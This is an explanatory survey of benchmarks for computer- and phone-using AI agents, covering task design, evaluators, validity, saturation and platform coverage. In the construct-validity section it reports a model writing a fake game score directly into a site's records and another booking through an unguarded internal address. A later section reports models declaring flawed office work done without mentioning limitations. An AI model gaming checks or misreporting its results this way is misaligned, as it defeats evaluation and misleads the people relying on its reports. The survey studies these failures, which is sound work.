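# Benchmarks for agents that operate computers and phones: why they are narrow and what a unified one would need to measure

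## What a GUI-agent benchmark consists of

A GUI agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by operating software through its graphical interface, using the same windows, buttons and menus a person would. On desktops, the common name is computer-use agent. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it reaches the goal or gives up. *ScreenSuite*, a collection of tests from the AI company Hugging Face, gives "Fill the rest of this Excel column" as a typical request and `click(x=130, y=540)` as a typical action.

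A benchmark for GUI agents consists of a set of such requests, the software to try them in, and a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. The result is usually a single percentage, the share of requests the agent completed. A score of 60% can mean quite different things on two benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in what the agent sees, what it may do, where it starts and how the outcome is judged.

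### One small request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to change cell B4 of an open spreadsheet to 120 and save the file. The agent receives the request and a first observation, which in the simplest set-up is a screenshot. Its model responds with an action, in this case a click at the pixel position of B4. The benchmark's software performs the click on the test machine and returns a new screenshot, so the model can check that B4 is selected. The model then sends the keystrokes for 120 and Enter, receives another screenshot, and sends Ctrl+S. The spreadsheet program may open a dialog about file formats, which the agent has to deal with before the file is saved. When the model concludes that the task is complete, it issues a special action, DONE, which ends the attempt. The complete, ordered record of observations and actions is called the trajectory.

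*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines this loop for an agent that browses the web. At step t, the model M receives a context made up of the observations and actions so far and the instruction I, `c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_t, I)`, and produces an action, `a_t = M(c_t)`. The environment E then returns the next observation, `o_(t+1) = E(o_t, a_t)`. In practice, *WebVoyager* keeps all earlier actions in the context but only the three latest observations, because too many old pages can confuse the agent. The harness, which is the software between the model and the computer, does this trimming, and changing it alone can change a score.

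The formula also leaves out the difference between what the screen shows and the machine's actual state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, therefore describes the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The machine has a state, which includes every file and setting. Each action turns one state into the next, and the agent sees only part of the state at any time. In the spreadsheet example, B4 can show 120 on the screen while the file on the disk still holds the old number.

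### The parts of a task

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state, an observation, an action space, a step limit and an evaluator. In the desktop suites, a configuration file holds the parts that vary from task to task. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to double the line spacing of two paragraphs. The file contains the request, the commands that download and open the document, the location of a correct copy, and the name of the function that compares the agent's document with that copy.

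The instruction should state a goal and leave the steps to the agent. For *WebArena*, a benchmark of web tasks, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) told their annotators to avoid tasks that could be finished in one or two actions, which ruled out "click the science subreddit" but allowed posting a greeting there. The wording also matters. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, an audit of He and colleagues' test, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) found a task that told the agent to "book" a hotel. The task's makers only wanted the agent to find one, but an agent that looked for the payment page would be following the instruction correctly.

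The starting state is the state of the computer or phone when the agent begins a task. People tend to ask for help in the middle of something, so Xie and colleagues start many tasks with documents open and windows arranged; their 369 tasks use 302 different starting states. Every attempt at a task also has to begin from the same state so that agents' results are comparable. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of phone tasks, even sets the emulated phone's clock back to 15 October 2023, 15:34 UTC, before each task.

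Most suites give the agent a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both as its observation. The accessibility tree is a structured text description of the items on a screen, which developers originally provided for screen readers. An agent that uses it doesn't have to read pixels, but the raw version in OSWorld ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Xie and colleagues had to filter it heavily before any model could use it.

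The action space is the set of actions the agent may take. OSWorld allows any mouse movement, click, drag or keystroke, and adds WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last for a task the agent considers impossible. WebArena also lets the agent select a button by its number in the page description, so the agent can pick from a list instead of locating the button on the screen. AndroidWorld has taps and swipes, plus a few shortcuts such as a function that sends a text message directly. An agent with that function can skip the messaging app's screens, so its success is weak evidence that it could have navigated them.

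The step limit stops agents that wander. Xie et al. and He et al. both set it at 15 in their experiments. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh et al., 2026), a benchmark spanning six platforms, allows up to 300 steps for tasks on a single platform. People needed an average of 67.54 steps for the tasks in its set.

The evaluator is the program, model or person that decides whether the attempt succeeded. In OSWorld, a "getter" function fetches the evidence, such as the finished spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and a second function compares it with what the task required. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 such evaluation functions, and writing and checking took about two hours per task. The whole benchmark took nine computer science students some 1,800 hours, which largely explains why suites of this kind have hundreds of tasks rather than tens of thousands.

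### What the usual formula leaves out

Most executable benchmarks score an attempt by some version of

score = g(final state)

where g is the evaluator for that task. Shen and colleagues adopt exactly this rule. Its great merit is that it accepts any route: the agent may save with Ctrl+S, through the File menu or with the toolbar icon, and the file comes out the same.

The formula has no term for the route an agent takes. If two agents reach the same end state, they get the same score, even if one took 12 steps and the other 200, or if one broke a condition along the way and tidied up afterwards. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn of this last case in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, where the end looks right but an intermediate constraint did not hold. Damage elsewhere on the machine affects the score only if g checks for it. For example, a check that opens the spreadsheet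 and reads only B4 will pass an agent that also wiped column C.

Some requests don't change the state. WebArena includes questions such as when the user last bought shampoo, and answering them correctly doesn't change the shop's database. Zhou and colleagues therefore define their reward over the whole sequence of actions and intermediate states, and compare the agent's reply with a reference answer. OSWorld has a similar problem with its 30 impossible tasks, for which the right response is FAIL. An agent that did nothing and declared DONE would leave the same files, so the evaluator also has to check the last action.

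A benchmark also has to define which state counts as final. OSWorld lets a task's configuration run commands after the agent stops and before the check, and Xie and colleagues mention saving a file as one use. If the spreadsheet task saved the file this way, an agent that typed 120 but never saved would pass. Without that step, the same agent would fail, as it should, because the user asked for a saved file. Shen and colleagues list this kind of error, where the screen looks correct but the stored result is wrong, among the most frequent in their tests.

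A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring partly finished tasks. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to turn on Wi-Fi and open an app, and each step earns half a point. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an agent that only turned on Wi-Fi would get zero.

### Four families of test

Some tests don't run the full loop. The easiest to run use still screenshots and measure grounding, the ability to find the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known one, ScreenSpot. It pairs over 600 screenshots from iOS, Android, macOS, Windows and the web with 1,272 short instructions (the count given in *GUI-Actor*, 2025). The model gives a point, which counts as correct if it falls inside the box that annotators drew around the target. Cheng and colleagues' own model averaged 53.4%, and on desktop screens it found 72.2% of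 text targets but only 30.0% of icons and widgets. Later, ScreenSpot-v2 corrected annotation errors, and ScreenSpot-Pro moved to 1,581 tasks in 23 professional applications.

A grounding test can easily cover many platforms because nothing has to run. It can show that a model finds B4 when told to, but not whether the model can determine that the file still needs saving or how to respond to the dialog. Cheng and colleagues found that better grounding went with better results on three agent tests, so the skill matters. But Dong and colleagues caution that progress in grounding does not by itself imply reliable professional work, where the agent has to keep pursuing a goal as the document changes.

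A second approach compares the agent's actions with a recording of a person doing the same task. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, saving the pages and recording the clicks and keystrokes crowdworkers used to do each task, 7.3 actions on average. At each step of a recording, the model gets the saved page and the recorded actions so far, and has to predict the next action. A task counts as completed only if every step matches. On new tasks from familiar websites, the model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps and 5.2% of whole tasks right.

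Such a test can cover a wide range of real websites, and anyone can rerun it on the same saved pages. Its score is hard to interpret, though, because the test is easier than real use in one way and harder in another. The agent is given the correct history at each step, so it does not have to deal with its own earlier mistakes. But it must also follow the recorded route. In the spreadsheet example, an agent that opened the File menu where the person pressed Ctrl+S could fail the step. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their saved pages produce such false failures. Rawles and colleagues call the method potentially misleading for this reason, and add that it leaves no room for an agent to notice and correct an error.

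Executable environments remove both distortions by letting the agent act in working software and inspecting the result. WebArena runs its own copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and scripts return them to a fixed initial state. OSWorld runs Ubuntu Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the benchmark can restore from a snapshot. AndroidWorld uses an emulated Pixel 6 phone with 20 apps. Its 116 tasks are templates that it fills with random names, dates and numbers, so an agent cannot simply memorise the test. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, however, that only the details of the request vary systematically, not the look of the interface or the data already in the apps, and that no automatic check confirms in advance that every random combination is solvable.

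This family of benchmarks comes closest to measuring whether an agent can finish a job, and it can do so repeatably. But it can't measure how the agent fares on software that can't be reproduced in a controlled environment. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone, which rules out most banking, shopping and messaging services. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) note in *An Illusion of Progress?* that modern websites are so hard to replicate fully that the variety of sites stays small.

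Tests on live websites are more realistic but messier. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 real sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, with their pop-ups, advertisements and awkward date pickers. Because the researchers cannot inspect a database such as Amazon's, a person or a model judges success from screenshots. Only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer that He and colleagues considered stable even in the short term. They also left out sites that need a login or show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Without a login, an agent can do little beyond finding things.

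Tasks that ask an agent to find information can be easy. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that types one query into Google and opens a result, and it solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On their replacement benchmark, which has 300 tasks across 136 sites, the same agent solved 22%. Tasks on live sites also go out of date. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, many now past, and when Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, 47% were invalid or had an outdated reference route. A site may also show different pages to visitors in Europe and the United States.

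Akkil and colleagues fixed what they could in WebVoyager. Their version computes dates relative to the day of the test, names the site the agent must use and replaces the easiest questions. OpenAI's Operator agent scored 68.6% on it, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The new test has harder tasks as well as stricter rules, so the difference does not measure how much the earlier figure was inflated. Still, an agent's score on a live test can change by many points because of choices that most publications never mention.

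### From MiniWoB to OSWorld

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues began this line of work in 2017 with *World of Bits*. They wanted agents to use the web through low-level keyboard and mouse actions, and they cached web traffic to keep tasks reproducible. Their MiniWoB consisted of about 100 kinds of small exercise on simplified pages. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) extended it to MiniWoB++, with longer tasks, looser language and layouts that change between attempts. The computer-use part of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent later had the codename "World of Bits 2", a member of the team told an interviewer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

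Larger tests became worthwhile once language models could follow open-ended requests. Mind2Web and WebArena appeared within about a month of each other in 2023. Mind2Web used saved copies of real websites, while WebArena used working imitations. WebVoyager tested agents on the live web in January 2024. OSWorld covered whole desktops in April, including 101 tasks that need more than one application, and AndroidWorld applied a comparable approach to phones in May. WindowsAgentArena extended it to Windows 11 in September and could run all tasks in parallel, which cut an evaluation from as much as a day to about 20 minutes.

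| Suite | Platform | Applications or sites | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ (2018) | Synthetic web pages | 1 | 114 templates |
| Mind2Web (2023) | Web, saved pages | 137 | 2,350 |
| WebArena (2023) | Web, self-hosted copies | 6 | 812, from 241 templates |
| WebVoyager (2024) | Web, live | 15 | 643 |
| OSWorld (2024) | Ubuntu | 9 | 369 |
| AndroidWorld (2024) | Android | 20 | 116 templates |
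| WindowsAgentArena (2024) | Windows 11 | 11 | 154 |

The application counts come from Rawles and colleagues. Papers sometimes disagree even on simple counts. For MiniWoB++, Deng and colleagues give 100 tasks, while Xie and colleagues give 125. The two desktop suites have separate rows but are not fully independent, because Bonatti and colleagues adapted about two thirds of their Windows tasks from OSWorld.

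When these benchmarks were released, the best agent completed 14.41% of tasks on WebArena, compared with 78.24% for people. The figures were 12.24% and 72.36% on OSWorld, and 30.6% and 80.0% on AndroidWorld. Those gaps are now out of date. In 2026, Shen and colleagues found that three frontier models beat the human reference on OS-Omni's much longer Linux tasks, but the best model still trailed people by more than 25 points on iOS and macOS.

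## What "narrow" means and why it matters

Gaps in coverage mattered little when agents failed most tasks on every suite, because a score of 12% was poor whatever it measured. Agents now pass most tasks on the older suites, so readers have to decide what a pass is evidence of. Critics often call these benchmarks narrow, which can mean either of two faults that exam designers have long distinguished.

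### Two notions from measurement theory

A test's construct is the ability its makers want to measure. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), named two main threats to reading a score as a measure of its construct. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test "fails to include important dimensions or facets" of the ability, as when a driving test never leaves an empty car park. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something besides the ability. If a test of subject knowledge has difficult passages to read, people who know the subject but read poorly score too low, which Messick calls irrelevant difficulty. There is also irrelevant easiness, as when a musician scores too high in a sight-reading exam because they already know the piece.

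GUI-agent benchmarks omit parts of the skill they are meant to measure, and their scores also reflect things unrelated to it. As a test of computer use in general, OSWorld leaves out Windows, macOS and every phone. Faulty scoring makes tasks harder for reasons unrelated to computer use. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, mostly because the evaluator had rejected a valid result. Contamination makes tasks easier, since a system that saw them in training can succeed by recalling them.

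Messick also held that both threats are present in every assessment, and that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. On that view, OSWorld can be a good measure of desktop work on Ubuntu but a poor measure of computer use in general.

It can be hard to decide what counts as irrelevant. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite on a website. The model read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations, and sent the booking there without using the page. This is a legitimate success if the construct is getting bookings made, but if it is operating software through the screen, the unguarded address makes the task easier in an irrelevant way. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to write a score of 150 directly into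 the site's records, which is a failure under either definition of the construct.

Messick calls judgements about which skills belong in a test "tricky and contentious" even for school exams. For example, skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the wider ability that American teachers' standards call mathematical power. A GUI benchmark therefore needs a stated construct, meaning the ability it is supposed to measure, before anyone can say what it leaves out.

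### Where a suite can be narrow

If the construct is carrying out a user's requests on a computer or phone, a suite can be narrow in at least eight respects.

| Respect | A narrow suite has | What goes unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | One operating system, or only the web | Other systems' menus, gestures and settings |
| Application | A few free programs, or sites without a login | Professional software, banking, private accounts |
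| Interaction channel | Only clicks and keys, or only commands and code | Work by the other route, and the choice between them |
| Input form | A clean text description of every screen | Programs that offer the agent only pixels |
| Task horizon | Tasks of a few steps | Keeping track of a job over hundreds of steps |
| Changing state | A machine that changes only when the agent acts | New messages, expired sessions, other people's edits |
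| Language and user | Full instructions in one language, from no one in particular | Vague requests, other languages, a person's habits and history |
| Evaluator | One check of the final state | Reliability, side effects, the route taken |

Some of these choices cause both faults. A suite that supplies a tidy accessibility tree excludes software that has none and makes the remaining tasks easier than they would be for someone looking at the screen.

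The table includes the evaluator because it limits what a score can measure, even though it doesn't change the tasks. As *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out, a final-success score shows whether an agent completed a task but not how reliably. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used more than 2,800 subgoals to score over 300 desktop tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The lower score is a little surprising, because credit for subgoals usually raises a score. One possible reason is that agents sometimes reach the right end state without completing the expected steps.

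### The argument from narrowness

The case against the current suites has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Current suites sample a small region of what people do with computers.
2. Performance in that region does not carry over to the rest.
3. People read the scores as measures of general ability.
4. So the scores mislead.

A small calculation shows how much depends on premise 2. Suppose a suite represents a fifth of all computer work, and an agent completes 90% of its tasks. The agent's success rate over all computer work is then

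0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × r

where r is its success rate on the other four fifths. If nobody knows r, the total could be anywhere from 18% to 98%. If r also happens to be 90%, the suite is narrow but its score is right.

Testing Premise 1 requires an inventory of computer work and a count of how much of it the suites cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a similar count for AI tests in general. That count matched 194,955 benchmark questions to the capabilities listed in a taxonomy from the EU's AI Act and found none on evading human oversight or on self-replication. The evidence for GUI agents is rougher but also suggests narrow coverage. Shen and colleagues observe that most suites still concentrate on one family of platforms or one kind of interface, or have their own rules for running agents. *iOSWorld* (2026) adds that the web and desktop suites mostly use impersonal or single-user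 environments and explicit instructions. Premise 1 is probably true, although nobody can say what percentage of computer work the suites cover without the inventory.

Testing premise 2 requires results for the same agents on several suites. If two GUI suites measure the same general ability, agents that do well on one should do well on the other. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes this check, called convergent validity, and a second one, discriminant validity, which checks that a test's results don't agree with those of tests for different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

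Published leaderboards are a poor basis for this comparison because their entries differ in more than the model. Steel, a company that maintains a public tracker of agent scores, advises reading each WebVoyager entry as the result of a full system, including its prompt, browser software and retry policy.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested Claude Code, working through the command line and running on Claude Opus 4.7, on two suites of phone tasks. It completed 71.8% of tasks on AndroidWorld but only 51.9% on MobileWorld. Some phone tasks are impossible from the command line, but this explains little of the drop, since the command line is sufficient for similar shares of the two suites (88.8% of AndroidWorld and 86.3% of MobileWorld). The 20-point drop is good evidence that a score on one suite is a poor guide to the score on the other. However, MobileWorld's tasks are also longer, and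 more of them involve several applications, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar software and how much from harder tasks.

Premise 3 is about readers, so it needs evidence of what people conclude from scores. Companies encourage general conclusions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, has a section headed "The world's best computer use model". The computer-use scores on the same page range from 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the grounding test, to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI prints the whole range, but a reader who remembers the heading and one score could get a very different idea of what the model can do depending on which score it is.

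*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes a harsher view from Raji and colleagues, that presenting a benchmark as general purpose is "ultimately dangerous and deceptive". Asking the people who buy and deploy agents what they infer from a score would provide better evidence for premise 3.

### How much room the older suites have left

Agents have passed the human score on OSWorld. OSWorld-Verified, the July 2025 rebuild of the benchmark, fixed more than 300 task bugs, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on it, compared with 72.4% for people. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.4%. *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026) reports that an agent from the Zhejiang company Shizai took first place on the OSWorld leaderboard in August 2026 with 90.2%.

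AndroidWorld is in a similar state. LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores, lists 85.1% for H Company's Holo4-27B on 28 September 2026, at $0.08 per task. That is about five points above the human score. Another agent, AGI-0, had already reached 97.4% in October 2025, so the highest score a reader finds also depends on which submissions a site tracks.

Agents have more room to improve on WebArena. At the end of June 2026, the best entry on Steel's tracker, WebTactix, completed 74.3% of the 812 tasks, about four points below the human score.

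Agents can pass the human score on a benchmark before it is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to distinguish them. Of the three suites, AndroidWorld is closest to saturation and WebArena is furthest from it. The remaining points are also less informative than the ones agents have already earned. As agents improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but broken tasks and grading errors remain until someone fixes them, so faults in the test cause a growing share of the remaining failures. OpenAI's computer-use table for Astra includes none of the three suites. Its desktop entry is OSWorld 2.0, a newer suite with longer tasks.

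### A new test that was saturated on arrival

New benchmarks can be saturated too, not just old ones that developers have had years to work on. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, reported this problem with its new benchmark of office work in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026).

The benchmark has 52 main tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each task gives the model a short brief and some input files stored in a real OneDrive folder. The model gets only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes. It has no accessibility tree or direct access to the files, and it can't read a spreadsheet's cells from the page's code because Office draws much of its interface as a picture. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with a time limit of two hours. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. In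 a sample task, the model has to fill in a missing total in cell C5, and the program checks that C5 is right and that the other cells are unchanged.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Two tasks that require following a drawn line accounted for most of the lost points. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three models scored at least 99.5%, so the order of the top four depends on the two line-following tasks. Opus must have earned roughly half the points on those two.

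Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and enlarging the parts where agents had gone wrong. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use. Fairness matters because ambiguous instructions or a faulty evaluator can also lower scores, but only by adding difficulty unrelated to browser use.

The result is strong evidence about a limited range of tasks, which use one company's office software in a browser, with files that nobody else is editing. The title's "browser-based office work" covers more than that, since plenty of office work takes place in accounting systems, booking sites and email. The score also doesn't measure whether an agent detects its own mistakes. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model ended by reporting the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

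### Do high scores mean the problem is solved?

After trying Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on everyday jobs, the education consultant Furze (2026) concluded in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". Roughly, this view holds that agents may simply have acquired the ability while critics keep moving the target. A few personal trials are a small sample, but the office study is better evidence, because it looked hard for weaknesses in browser use and found very few. The natural conclusion is that the best models can do work that resembles those 52 tasks. That conclusion applies to other software only if r in the formula above is also high, which the study did not measure, and making tasks harder within the same three programs does not widen the test.

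Another objection is that narrow tests are more useful to developers. *PPT-Eval* has only 120 tasks, all in PowerPoint. Its rubrics give credit for intermediate steps, take off points for unnecessary changes and ugly slides, and explain the result in words. A developer can act on that more easily than on an average over six platforms. Similarly, Dong argues that an agent that makes keyboard errors needs a different remedy from one that clicks in the wrong place. The office study's limited scope also allowed Artificial Analysis to trace most lost points to misread screens.

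This objection is right, and it does not conflict with the argument from narrowness. Readers can already tell from PPT-Eval's name what it covers, so premise 3 hardly applies to it. A shared benchmark would still need labeled parts that each isolate one skill.

The hardest objection to premise 2 is that scores may fall on a new test just because it is more difficult. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports an extreme case, AA-Briefcase, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis. Its tasks are projects built from thousands of scattered emails, messages and meeting transcripts. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of them. The tasks are hard to complete in full however the agent approaches them, and because AA-Briefcase is not a GUI test, the low score is not evidence that agents struggle with unfamiliar interfaces.

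To separate breadth from difficulty, a study has to hold difficulty roughly constant while the software changes. One way is to use human performance on the same tasks as the measure of difficulty. Compared with human performance, the best agents' results are uneven across platforms, as the OS-Omni scores for Linux, iOS and macOS showed. This unevenness supports premise 2 better than a raw fall in score does. But human performance is an imperfect measure, because tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. For example, most people can easily follow a drawn line, but failures at this accounted for most of the points the leading models lost in the office study.

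Steelman Labs thinks agents did well on the older suites because those suites simplified the environment, so high scores might not carry over. With few exceptions, the screens hardly changed on their own, had clean text descriptions, and offered a small set of predefined actions. Ordinary software is messier, and agents that lack the skill to handle it look for ways around the interface, as in the hotel booking. Steelman Labs builds computer-use agents with a separate component for fine control of the mouse and keyboard, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that larger general models won't be enough.

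Parts of the case quickly became outdated. In July 2026 Steelman Labs gave 26.2% as the best result on Agents' Last Exam, and by September OpenAI was reporting 59.3% for Astra. The office study also counts against the idea that agents depend on clean text. Its models worked only from pixels, and five of them, including Terra, Opus 5.5 and Sol, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving.

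The claim about static screens holds up better. A spreadsheet stays the same however long the model takes to choose its next click, so the office study can't show how well an agent works when the screen changes before it acts. Steelman Labs points to WebGames, a set of simple tasks that need an ordinary user's reaction time and motor control. People succeed on more than 95% of them. Steelman Labs says models are far behind but doesn't give their scores. A fairer test would give the same agent the same task on a static page and on one that keeps changing.

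## Which platforms and applications to cover

A suite can be broad in its platforms, its applications or the devices a task spans, and breadth in one doesn't guarantee breadth in the others. Platform coverage is the range of operating systems an agent has to act on, plus the web. Application coverage is the range of programs and sites it has to use, and how much of each one the tasks require. Cross-device coverage is the extent to which tasks need more than one machine, such as turning notes on a phone into a report on a laptop.

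A benchmark could cover every major platform but very little software, for example by repeating the same alarm-clock task on six operating systems. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead covers 94 apps on a single platform.

### MMBench-GUI: six platforms, mostly in still pictures

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is an early suite that spans Windows, macOS, Linux, iOS, Android and the web. Its 8,123 items fall into four levels. At level 1, the agent answers a multiple-choice question about a screenshot. At level 2, which tests grounding, it locates a target from either a description of how the target looks or a hint about what it does. Level 3 tasks use one live application, and level 4 tasks need several. Levels 1 and 2 draw on the same screenshots, so a developer can check whether a model that misreads a screen also clicks in the wrong place.

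| Platform | Items on still screenshots | Live tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 1,356 | 180 |
| macOS | 943 | 70 |
| Linux | 975 | 369 |
| iOS | 989 | 0 |
| Android | 1,612 | 146 |
| Web | 1,281 | 202 |

About 88% of the items use still screenshots. All of the iOS items do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the restrictions of Apple's system. Most of the live tasks come from OSWorld, AndroidWorld, WebArena and WindowsAgentArena, so a good result on them adds little evidence beyond a good result on those suites. The macOS tasks are new and cover nine applications.

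Some of the live tasks are also quite simple. In one example from level 4, the hardest, the agent works out the time between two dates in Windows Calculator and saves the answer in a text file with Notepad (Wang and colleagues, supplement to the 2026 conference version). This is a fair test of whether the agent can carry a result from one program to another, but weak evidence that it could manage Excel or a video editor.

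### OS-Omni: live tasks on all six

Shen and colleagues wrote 48 live tasks for each of the same six platforms and added 12 workflows that join a desktop to an Android phone, for a total of 300 tasks. On every platform, the agent receives only screenshots. To keep the platforms comparable, annotators estimated how many steps a person would need for each task and revised tasks whose estimates differed greatly from the rest. They also checked that the evaluator accepted a worked solution to each task and rejected typical failures. Thirty graduate students spent about 2,800 hours on this work.

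A controlled test can't use real banks, shops and travel sites, so Shen and colleagues wrote 18 mock applications that they control, and 180 of the 300 tasks use at least one. Nine, including OpenBank, OpenShop and OpenTrip, imitate consumer services and run on several platforms. The other nine run in a browser and stand in for software such as spreadsheets, mail clients and 3D editors. Each application starts from fixed accounts and records, and the date in OpenBank is always set to 1 June 2026, so a request about next week's transfer means the same thing in every run. The applications also log events such as submitted payments, so the evaluator can detect if an agent has paid twice.

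Shen and colleagues tested nine models. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of people and of the best three.

| | Linux | Web | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS | Desktop and phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6 | 76.9 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 75.2 | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4 | 70.8 | 81.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 41.7 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6 | 87.5 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
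| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8 | 81.3 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 39.6 | 18.8 | 50.0 |

All three models beat people on Linux, but the best of them trails people by 25.6 points on macOS and 33.5 on iOS. People's scores hardly vary across the six platforms. Two of the models also beat people on Android, so phones in general don't seem to be the problem. The web tasks run in Chrome on an Ubuntu machine, so the Web and Linux scores are not fully independent.

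### Why agents do worse on Apple's systems

*MacArena*, a 2026 benchmark of 421 macOS tasks, points out that developers use OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, both to measure agents and to train them with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to MacPaw, a Mac software company that hosts the project's page, 221 of MacArena's tasks are ports from OSWorld, 151 come from an earlier macOS suite, and 49 are new and native to macOS. Models that ranked higher on the ported tasks ranked lower on the native ones, where a leading model trailed by more than 26%. A harder platform would lower every model's score, but a change in ranking means that something differs between the models, and the simplest explanation is their training.

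OS-Omni has the same pattern. Gemini ranks first on Linux, followed by Astra and then Opus, and the order is reversed on both macOS and iOS. Only five tasks separate the three on Linux, so that order could be chance, but on iOS Opus solved 20 tasks and Gemini solved nine.

An agent that works from the screen can also complete many tasks on macOS. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its agent, using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, completed 69.2% of *MacAgentBench* (2026), a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. The official evaluator gave it no credit for any of the 12 clock tasks, so the true figure may be slightly higher. The result fits the training explanation, but MacAgentBench's tasks may simply be easier than OS-Omni's.

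Shen and colleagues also point to the controls. Changing a calendar entry takes one dialog on a desktop, while on a phone it may involve picker wheels (the spinning columns for dates and times), pop-up sheets and an on-screen keyboard. This could explain some of the iOS gap, but it can't explain the macOS results, because the agent has a mouse and keyboard there just as on Linux. The good Android results also weaken this explanation. The format of the actions may matter too. Models write Python code on the desktops and standard Android commands on Android, but on iOS they must use a format that Shen and colleagues defined themselves, which is presumably much rarer in training data.

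Tool support makes a large difference on iOS. In *iOSWorld*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26.3% of tasks from screenshots alone and 51.9% when it also had the accessibility tree and extra actions, such as opening an app by name. Weaker models gained nothing from this help, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 26.3% to 15.8%. An agent wouldn't have the same help outside a laboratory, because the tree comes from an Apple testing tool that needs a Mac running Xcode. OS-Omni withholds the tree on every platform, so its absence alone doesn't explain why agents score so much lower on iOS than on Android. It might if iOS screens are harder to read from pixels, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

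*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with two sets of tools on 28 macOS tasks that require the graphical interface. The model completed 24 tasks with one set and 25 with the other. With the better set, half of its calls went through the accessibility interface. However, the tasks come from Clock, Safari, System Settings and Contacts, so the high score may be due as much to the simplicity of the tasks as to the tools.

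The matching also left differences in difficulty. Shen and colleagues found that people took an average of 89.43 steps on macOS tasks and 45.63 on Android tasks. (The macOS tasks took people less time, 165 seconds against 207, so steps aren't the same as effort.) Tasks with more steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. If Opus were equally likely to make such a mistake at every step on both platforms, its 81.3% on Android would correspond to about 67% on macOS, but it scored 54.2%. This crude model assumes that the ratio of macOS to Android steps is the same for agents as for people. On this model, the number of steps explains roughly half of the drop.

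The mock applications are also unevenly spread. Only two Linux tasks use one, compared with 27 each on macOS and iOS. Linux tasks mostly use LibreOffice, GIMP and other programs covered by years of public tutorials that models have been trained on, whereas no model had been trained on OpenBank. This difference does not appear to be a serious confound, because the best models beat people on both Android and the web, where mock applications appear in 43 tasks and all 48 tasks respectively.

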